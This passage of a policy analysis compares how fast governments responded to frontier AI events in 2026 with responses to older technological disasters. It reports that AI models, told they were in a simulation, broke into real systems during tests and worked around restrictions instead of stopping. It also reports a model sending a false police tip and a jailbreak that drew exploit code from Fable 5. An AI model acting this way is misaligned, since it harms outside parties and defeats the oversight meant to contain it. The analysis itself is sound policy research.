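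On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. According to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), soon had to take its announcement down while the White House worked out its own order. The order the White House later issued gave CAISI no role.

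President Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May, 44 days after the Mythos announcement, at a ceremony with technology executives, but he rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), citing press reports, attributes the rejection to objections from David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Trump himself said he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

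The postponement lasted only twelve days, far less than most of the delays in the table, but it had a larger effect on the order's contents. CSIS compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found them largely similar, except that the government's early access to new models had shrunk from 90 days to 30. At a Senate hearing on 3 June, Bessent denied that anyone had scaled the order back and told Senator Mark Warner that it balanced innovation and safety very well, according to FedScoop (2026). A record of delays alone would show that opponents held up the order for less than two weeks, but would omit the 60-day cut in review time.

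The order set up a voluntary system. Agencies would design a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the developer of any model that scored above a set threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order expressly says it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. CSIS doubts that the order will change much, because the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

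A national security memorandum followed on 5 June. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a demanding timetable for new strategies and for revising the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that national security staff depend on. Much of this concerns the government's own use of AI, so the 59-day delay is a less precise measure of the reaction to Mythos than the 56-day delay before the order, which CSIS traces directly to the model.

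### Did agencies meet the order's deadlines?

Trump's executive order on collaboration with AI developers gave agencies 30 days for some tasks and 60 for others. The 30-day deadline fell on 2 July, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 August as the 60-day deadline.

| Task | Due | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | Launched publicly on 14 July |
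| Binding cyber defence directives for civilian agencies | 2 July | Lawyers still expected them on 29 July |
| Classified test of models' hacking ability | 1 August | Secret, so outsiders can't check |
| Voluntary framework for early access | 1 August | Complete on time, according to a White House official |

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, collects reports of flaws that AI tools find, checks them and decides which flaws need fixing first. It launched twelve days after the 2 July deadline, but CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the White House said it had already begun to take in reports, so it may have formally existed by the deadline. Officials saved time by using an existing disclosure platform. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle passes selected reports to this platform, which Carnegie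 Mellon University has run since 2020.

At the end of July, companies still had no guidance on how to take part in the clearinghouse or how the government would protect what they submitted. The main federal law that shields companies when they share such information was due to expire on 30 September. K&L Gates advised companies to consider these legal questions before submitting anything. Such sensible caution is one reason a clearinghouse can be open but little used.

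The only evidence that the 60-day framework was finished on time is the government's word. An unnamed official told Axios on 3 August that it "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). At a meeting with companies the next day, participants were still discussing whether they needed another session to settle the details (高, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026). People briefed on the text told Axios that it had no clear definition of a state-of-the-art model or of a national security risk, and that it excluded open models (*Scoop*, 2026).

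The White House also decided not to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that companies outside the meeting might decline to volunteer because they did not know what they would be joining. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This deadline is best recorded as "reportedly met", which covers only finishing the document and does not show when testing under the framework started.

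The order also gave the government's personnel office 60 days to hire more security specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025. The programme had hired ten people by late May, Defense One (2026) reports.

### How fast did anyone fix the flaws?

Restricting Mythos Preview was meant to give defenders time to fix software before attackers had similar tools, so the speed of those fixes is a better measure of the practical response than the date of any order.

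Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, quickly fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, releasing the fixes on 21 April. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that this took more than 100 developers about two months, so most of the work came before the public announcement. Companies that scanned their own code also moved fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

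Fixes to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic passes a possible flaw to an outside security firm for checking, or sometimes reports it directly, and the maintainers then have to write and release a fix. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* records the totals. The figures for 22 May come from Coopersmith (2026), and the later ones from the version Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

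| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. By then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average can include only patched flaws, so it omits the other 455, which are censored cases and may include the hardest to patch.

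The November total of 629 patches allows a rough correction. Even if every patch fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by then would still have been open 164 days later, well past the 90 days that the software industry normally allows before publishing a flaw. Since that is more than half, the median delay would exceed five months. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it has since removed duplicates and some withdrawn reports from its totals, and it also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The median would fall below five months only if Anthropic had missed at least 170 or so patches among the early reports, or removed about 340 of those reports from its totals.

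VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes the record look worse than this by comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of less than 1%. The larger number counts every candidate the models produced, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported to a maintainer. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in a public ledger that covers only some of the findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the critique against the dashboard and concluded that part of it is correct and part rests on a misreading.

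VulnCheck's claims about quality are better supported. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% also includes real bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders could not examine the data, and wrote that there was "something fishy" about it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). The dashboard has since become more detailed, but the share of bugs patched is still low.

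The main limit is how fast people can review and fix the reported flaws. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step in its own process, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. A developer known as pancake maintains radare2, a code analysis tool of more than a million lines, as a hobby. His project's policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours, but in late October he received 372 reports in one night, all seemingly genuine. Patches also don't protect users until they install them, and the dashboard does not measure installation.

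### Fable 5 and the three-day directive

The government acted much faster against Fable 5. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to press reports cited by Just Security.

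On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The delay was three days measured from release, but zero measured from public disclosure of the jailbreak, because outsiders learned about the jailbreak and the directive on the same day.

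Lutnick could move this quickly because the statute already existed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Such a letter requires no vote, public consultation or published text. The department often uses these letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

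Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

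Both were doubtful fits. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its code or trained parameters, as controlled technology. It had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power over remote access that it relied on in the letter. The military intelligence rule concerns named countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

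The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

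### Did speed cost quality?

Critics called the directive improvised. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" that officials would loosen chip exports to China while cutting allied governments off from a model they were using to defend their own systems. The directive also fit poorly with the memorandum of 5 June, in which the government insisted that no vendor should be able to switch off AI that American security depends on. A week later, the government made a vendor cut off its allies' access to AI they were using for their own security.

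Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provides the best evidence about the danger. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is right, the directive withdrew one product while others with the same ability stayed on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which covers only the technique in Amazon's report. But the company also reports that government testers from CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

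The officials had some reason to impose the ban. On 12 June they had a report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills, and they could not yet know what two weeks of testing would show. They could easily lift a temporary ban, but they could not take back anything the model had already given a criminal. The ban also led to a better defence against the technique.

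Even so, the critics were right about the scope, had good reasons to doubt the legal basis and were probably right about the danger. The most useful check, trying the same prompts on older models, takes hours or days, and the centre that could have done it is in Lutnick's own department. A decision on the following Monday or Tuesday would still have been among the fastest in the table. Haste mattered here mainly because officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft one. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

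The directive also changed how other companies behaved. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that on 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI was not under an order to do this, but the government had just taken a competitor's main product off the market for two weeks.

### Break-ins during tests

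In four disclosures between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real. At about the same time, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had similarly hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta and Google later acknowledged break-ins of their own.

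The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the framework that the June order had already scheduled, not to respond to Anthropic's first disclosure five days earlier. Congress was not mainly concerned with the break-ins at that point either. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to ask what standards the administration used to judge models and what had justified the controls on Anthropic, and called for legislation with clear public rules.

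A direct response came at the end of September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met with Trump and then signed a joint commitment to independent audits and to internal controls to stop models from hacking other systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the officials announced no means of enforcement. In the same week, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and that the company had not acted on them. For OpenAI, at least, measuring the delay from public disclosure leaves out the months when some staff already saw the problem.

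Europe has been slower but has stronger legal powers. By mid-October, at most eleven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission asked its questions quickly but cannot punish the companies for the tests under the Act.

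Private plaintiffs have already filed a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law through the Hugging Face break-in. The case will test the argument that old, general laws already cover new systems, because the plaintiffs must persuade a court that the law applies to a company whose software broke in without being told to attack that target.

### A false tip and a broken signature scheme

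On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

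In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and did no known harm. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Measuring response time from public disclosure leaves out those two months, when nobody who could respond knew there was a problem.

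The response to an attack on HAWK shows how quickly people can act when a finding is clear and few of them are responsible. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic published the finding on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

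This reaction was close to the fastest possible, but the case was unusually easy. Other cryptographers could check the attack mathematically. No one had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it required no patches and cost customers nothing. If banks and browsers had already been using it, replacing it might have taken years, even if the announcement might still have taken only a day.

### From ChatGPT to enforceable law

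Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act late in the legislative process. The rules began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

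That is 44 months after ChatGPT and more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Debate took up less than half of the 44 months. The remaining 24 came after the Act was in force, an interval legislators chose so that companies and regulators could prepare.

American states began later and moved faster once they had a bill:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
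- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows 72 hours for incident reports. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028.

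Measuring the delay from ChatGPT gives only a rough figure because no single event prompted these laws. The Illinois law was signed about three months after Mythos, but using that as the delay would be misleading if the text was largely ready beforehand. The three laws are also similar enough that later legislators could borrow from earlier ones. 高 reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has encouraged this and wants California, New York and Illinois to adopt similar rules that Congress could then make national.

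Congress has not done so. A bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is in the House, but at the end of September Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, an especially clear example of the pacing problem. The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among its achievements a December 2025 order against state rules that the administration considers costly and inconsistent.

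The reporting deadlines, such as the 72-hour one, could shorten future delays, but only after someone notices an incident, which can take two months. The false police tip probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway.

### Which rules came first?

Several laws predated the events they might cover. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic announced Mythos and for seven when it disclosed the break-ins. The June order directed prosecutors to prioritize using the federal computer crime statute of 1986 against people who attack systems with AI. The export law behind the Fable 5 directive dated from 2018.

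The computer crime statute plainly covers criminals who use Mythos to break into computers, and it predates the model by decades, so its delay for that use is negative. Applying the export law to remote use of an AI model was a new legal theory, and a court would have to accept it before that law's delay could also be counted as negative. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls, the court may never rule on the theory.

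The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began three days after Anthropic's first disclosure of break-ins. The timing was a coincidence, because the Act's text and the enforcement date had both been settled in 2024, two years before the break-ins. A table that recorded only dates would misleadingly show Europe responding in three days, when enforcement has yet to begin.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests on powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, fifteen months before Mythos. Just Security points out that this discarded tools meant to reveal the kinds of risk his administration reacted to after Mythos. Part of the June 2026 response to Mythos was a weaker, voluntary replacement for what he had revoked.

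### Speed and legal force

Almost every response that arrived within four months of its event left companies free to refuse. Anthropic restricted its own model, six companies signed their own promises, and the executive order and memorandum instructed the government's own staff. Participation in Gold Eagle and the testing framework is voluntary. Only the export directive forced a company to act, and it lasted 18 days.

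The laws that bind companies came into force between 20 and 49 months after ChatGPT's release. Comparing them with the directive, which took three days, somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a statute for a whole continent involves more decisions than a letter to one firm, and legislators deliberately gave companies months or years to comply. The three days also exclude the time taken to create Lutnick's authority, which Congress had supplied eight years earlier. Fast binding action in this record came from stretching an old statute to cover a new case, which led to a lawsuit and an uncertain precedent.

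Companies' cooperation may not be entirely voluntary either. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. OpenAI's limited release in June supports her view. The government got much of the practical effect of a licence without a licensing law, but only for the companies it chose to approach and only while it remained interested. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot find out what it requires of companies or hold the government to it. The Illinois audits will have a public legal basis and will not depend on anyone's continued interest, but they do not start until 2028, about 21 months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

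## Choosing comparison cases from other technologies

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI, so forecasters have to use older technologies to estimate how long one would take. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate, and then adjust for how AI differs. The estimate depends largely on which cases they choose. For example, American regulators took three days to ground an airliner after a crash, but more than twelve years to finish a rule on executives' bonuses after a financial crisis.

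### A table of dated cases

The delays below are measured from when the danger became public, as they were for the AI events. The months are rounded, and "at least" again marks a censored case.

| Event | Became public | Response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine with a poisonous solvent | October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act signed | 25 June 1938 | 8 months |
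| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects | 26 November 1961 | Drug Amendments signed | 10 October 1962 | 10 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska | 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act signed | 18 August 1990 | 17 months |
| Collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act signed | 21 July 2010 | 22 months |
| Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | Cyber incident reporting law signed | 15 March 2022 | 10 months |
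| Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | First pipeline security directive | 27 May 2021 | 20 days |
| Second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX | 10 March 2019 | Groundings in China, the EU and the US | 11–13 March 2019 | 1 to 3 days |
| Biologists' public warning about recombinant DNA | 26 July 1974 | Federal research guidelines | 23 June 1976 | 23 months |
| *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill | 20 April 2010 | Federal statute on drilling safety | None by the end of 2025 | At least 188 months |
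| Equifax data breach | 7 September 2017 | General federal statute on data security | None by the end of 2025 | At least 99 months |
| Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking of US phone companies | Autumn 2024 | Federal statute on telecom security | Only a bill by September 2026 | Nearly 2 years so far |

Even in well-documented cases, researchers have to choose when to start measuring the delay. A German newspaper linked thalidomide to birth defects in November 1961, but most Americans first heard of the danger from the *Washington Post* on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris drug amendments 87 days after the *Post* story, and more than ten months after the German one.

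The cyber incident reporting law is a harder case still because the delay could be measured from any of three events. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to both Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds, the compromise of a software supplier that came to light in December 2020, and says Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. The delay is fifteen months from SolarWinds, ten months from Colonial Pipeline and nineteen days from the invasion. To avoid picking the most convenient figure, a forecaster has to choose the starting event before looking up the law.

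### Matching the instrument and the legal authority

The 737 MAX crashes show why the comparison should begin with the policy instrument, such as a grounding order or a new law. China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft one day after the second crash, Europe's after two days and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after three. All three already had the power to do so. Measured from the first crash, on 29 October 2018, the American grounding took 135 days. The FAA had responded to that crash within nine days, but only by ordering changes to the flight manual. Congress reformed the certification of new aircraft in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The delay therefore ranges from one day to more than two years, depending on which response is counted and which crash it is measured from.

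The pipeline directives also came quickly because the authority to issue them already existed. The attack on Colonial Pipeline cut off more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day for nearly a week and led to panic buying, according to S&P Global's *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government* (2021). Until then, operators had only voluntary security guidelines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as airports, did not track whether operators followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

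Twenty days after the attack, TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, name a coordinator available at any hour, and review their defences within 30 days. TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021) said more orders might follow, and a second directive in July required specific protections. TSA could move this fast because, as the congressional auditor GAO explains, it is allowed to issue such directives without notice or public comment.

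Officials with weak powers sometimes stretch the ones they have. In 1937 American law did not forbid the sale of an untested or poisonous medicine. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still able to seize Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this product had none, so the FDA could treat it as misbranded. If the maker had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

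The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October, three days after the first reports reached the American Medical Association. It sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who with their helpers recovered about 98% of the 240 gallons in circulation. The emergency response took days and weeks under a law widely considered obsolete, while the statute that fixed the law took eight months.

### Was a remedy already drafted?

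Eight months is fast for a major statute, but the bill that became the 1938 Act had languished for five years before the deaths led Congress to pass it, according to the FDA. Ballentine reports that most of the arguments had been settled by 1937 and that the bill had then stalled. In response to the disaster, Congress also added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

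Senator Estes Kefauver had also been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices, and his bill was already pending when news of the harm caused by thalidomide arrived from Germany. Bills on liability for oil spills had likewise been before Congress for well over a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

Dodd-Frank did not start from an existing draft. The Treasury published its plan for financial reform in June 2009, nine months after Lehman Brothers failed, and the statute took longer than any other in the table. It was also by far the largest, so we can't tell from this case alone how much of the delay came from the missing draft and how much from the law's size. Congress acted much faster on the bank rescue, authorizing $700 billion eighteen days after Lehman failed. This suggests that lawmakers can move that quickly when each day of delay does obvious harm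 and the main provision is money.

To judge readiness, a forecaster can look for a bill with full text, committee hearings and sponsors in both parties. The forecaster can also record when the bill was first introduced. If a bill had already been pending for five years when an event prompted its passage, the event determined when the process ended, but the time from the event to the signature leaves out most of the work.

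### Visible harm and the country

Thalidomide did most of its damage outside the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. Yet Congress passed a new drug law within a year. Britain passed its comparable statute, the Medicines Act, in 1968, and West Germany, where the drug was invented and harmed thousands of people, did not overhaul its drug law until 1976. Harm within a country was neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast statute. Even for the same drug, the American delay would have been a poor guide to the German one.

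Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is the main case in which people acted before any harm occurred. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on safety precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines sixteen months later. The pause began almost at once because the people who called for it ran many of the affected laboratories.

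The guidelines bound only researchers who received NIH funding. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to cover everyone else but passed none. This case supports an estimate of about two years from a warning to official guidelines, and it is some evidence against expecting a statute when nobody has been hurt.

### Why lists of famous laws mislead

People who argue that disasters produce laws usually start with the laws, such as the 1938 Act, the 1962 amendments and Dodd-Frank, and look back to the event that came before each one. Choosing cases this way leaves out disasters that no law followed.

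After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in 2010 killed eleven workers and released more than ten times as much oil. The Interior Department tightened its drilling rules, and in 2012 Congress sent most of the fines to the Gulf states, but it never passed a comparable statute on drilling safety. Someone who knew only about the 1990 law would have predicted such a statute by the end of 2011.

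Equifax, a credit reporting company, lost the personal data of about 147 million Americans. Bills on data breaches had been before Congress since 2005, so a draft remedy was available. A law signed eight months after Equifax disclosed the breach made it free for people to freeze their credit files, but companies still had no general federal duty to protect data. The case should count as a fast statutory response only if the question was about credit freezes.

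The Salt Typhoon hackers reached deep into American phone networks, and the first major bipartisan bill that the table records for that case appeared nearly two years later. The bill would set up a group of officials and companies to write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*), but it would not oblige phone companies to do anything. The Federal Communications Commission had tried a faster route in January 2025, ruling that an existing law required phone companies to secure their networks, but it reversed the ruling that November under new leadership.

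Leaving out such events makes a legislative response look faster and more certain than it is. The five statutes in the table have a median delay of about ten months. Adding the three events without a statute raises the median to between nineteen and twenty months and lowers the share of events followed by a statute from five in five to five in eight. Neither figure is a base rate, because the eight cases are well known and were not drawn at random, but the size of the change shows how much the omission matters.

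Slow laws also drop out of the lists because other events have usually happened by the time a statute passes ten years later, and writers credit the most recent one. The 737 MAX groundings, for example, look much slower when counted from the first crash rather than the second.

A better way to build the list is to start with events and decide which ones qualify before looking for responses. The list might include every breach that exposed the data of more than 100 million Americans, or every American oil spill above a certain size, with each event followed for the same number of years. Many of the events will have led to no response in that time, and they are needed to estimate how likely a response is.

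### From statute to working rule

The part of the 1938 Act that covered new drugs took effect the day President Roosevelt signed it. Many later statutes instead tell an agency to write the detailed rules, and until it does, companies have no new requirements to meet and carry on as before.

Dodd-Frank is the best-known example. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, reports that the Act required more than 400 rules within a year, and that agencies had written only 224 of them, not all final, by May 2023. That count comes from a House committee's tracker and is probably out of date, since the law firm Davis Polk had counted 274 finished rules by July 2016. Even by Davis Polk's count, agencies had left about three in ten of the required rules unfinished after six years. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not adopt the Act's rule on recovering executive bonuses based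 on faulty accounts until October 2022.

The oil law had the same problem on a smaller scale. Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that warn of tank leaks. In 2000, nine years after that deadline, a federal appeals court ordered the Coast Guard to finish them.

These are famous failures, and so they carry the same bias as lists of famous laws, only in the opposite direction. Studies that count all of an agency's statutes or deadlines are a better guide:

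| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that let the Interior Department make rules | 41% led to a final rule |
| Yackee and Yackee | The 72 of these that ordered a rule | 63% led to a final rule |
| Atherley | Deadlines that Congress set for 58 agencies, 1995–2014 | Agencies met 46% to 51% |
| Atherley | Deadlines that courts set | Agencies met nearly 80% |
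| Gersen and O'Connell | Rules that agencies completed under a deadline | 386 days late on average, 508 for significant rules |
| GAO, on the Clean Air Act | 338 actions required of the Environmental Protection Agency | 256 missed their deadline |

Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, matched each statute to the rules that cited it as their authority. Fewer than half of the statutes ever led to a proposed rule. Among those that did, the median wait for the first proposal was nineteen months, and about 80% of proposals became final. Many of the other statutes allowed a rule but didn't require one, so the department did not fail if it saw no need for a rule. The 27 statutes that required a rule but did not lead to one are more worrying.

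Some of these rules might have come after the data ended in 1990. To check, Yackee and Yackee looked only at statutes passed by 1980, which gave each at least ten years, and the results hardly changed, at 42% overall and 67% where Congress had ordered a rule. If this department had not proposed a rule within about three years, it usually never did. The study covers one department and its data are more than three decades old, so it is stronger evidence that agencies can ignore orders than of any particular rate today.

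In *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, Atherley (2015) found more than 1,400 missed deadlines, even with counting rules that favored the agencies, such as treating temporary rules as finished ones. Agencies meet court deadlines more often than congressional ones, partly because a judge can enforce an order, whereas Congress usually cannot sue. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of enforcement, because courts often set a date after hearing how much work remains, while Congress often sets one before work has started.

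*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell 2008, cited by Wu) reports average delays that give a rough correction for statutory deadlines. If a bill gives an agency one year, a forecaster should allow a little over two, and nearer two and a half for a significant rule. These are minimum corrections because the averages cover only rules that agencies finished. Atherley cites research finding that deadlines sped up proposals but were associated with poorer analysis, so a tight deadline may produce an earlier rule that is easier to overturn in court.

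### Colonial Pipeline, date by date

The attack on Colonial Pipeline led to emergency orders and a statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The statute covers pipelines, hospitals, banks, water companies and many other organizations. It requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule under which covered organizations must report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

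| Step | Date | Time from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ability exists: the DarkSide group's ransomware is in use | August 2020 | −9 months |
| Intruders enter Colonial's network | 29 April 2021 | −8 days |
| Company notices and shuts the pipeline; the public learns | 7 May 2021 | 0 |
| Harm: fuel deliveries stop | 7–12 May 2021 | 0 to 5 days |
| Official attention: emergency waiver for fuel truck drivers | 9 May 2021 | 2 days |
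| Emergency directive: decision | 27 May 2021 | 20 days |
| Emergency directive: legal force | 28 May 2021 | 21 days |
| Emergency directive: operators' first reviews due | Late June 2021 | 7 weeks |
| Statute: decision | 15 March 2022 | 10 months |
| CISA rule: proposal | 4 April 2024 | 35 months |
| CISA rule: deadline in the statute | October 2025 | 53 months |
| CISA rule: final text goes to the White House | 1 October 2026 | 65 months |
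| CISA rule: legal force, enforcement and compliance | Not by 10 November 2026 | At least 66 months |

The delay was ten months if measured to the signing of the law passed by Congress. If measured to a binding duty on a hospital or water company, it has lasted five and a half years so far. In July 2026, CISA still expected to finish the rule in September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found the rule listed as pending at the White House on 10 November, more than a year past the legal deadline. CISA had published a better incident reporting form the day before, but its use is voluntary for most companies.

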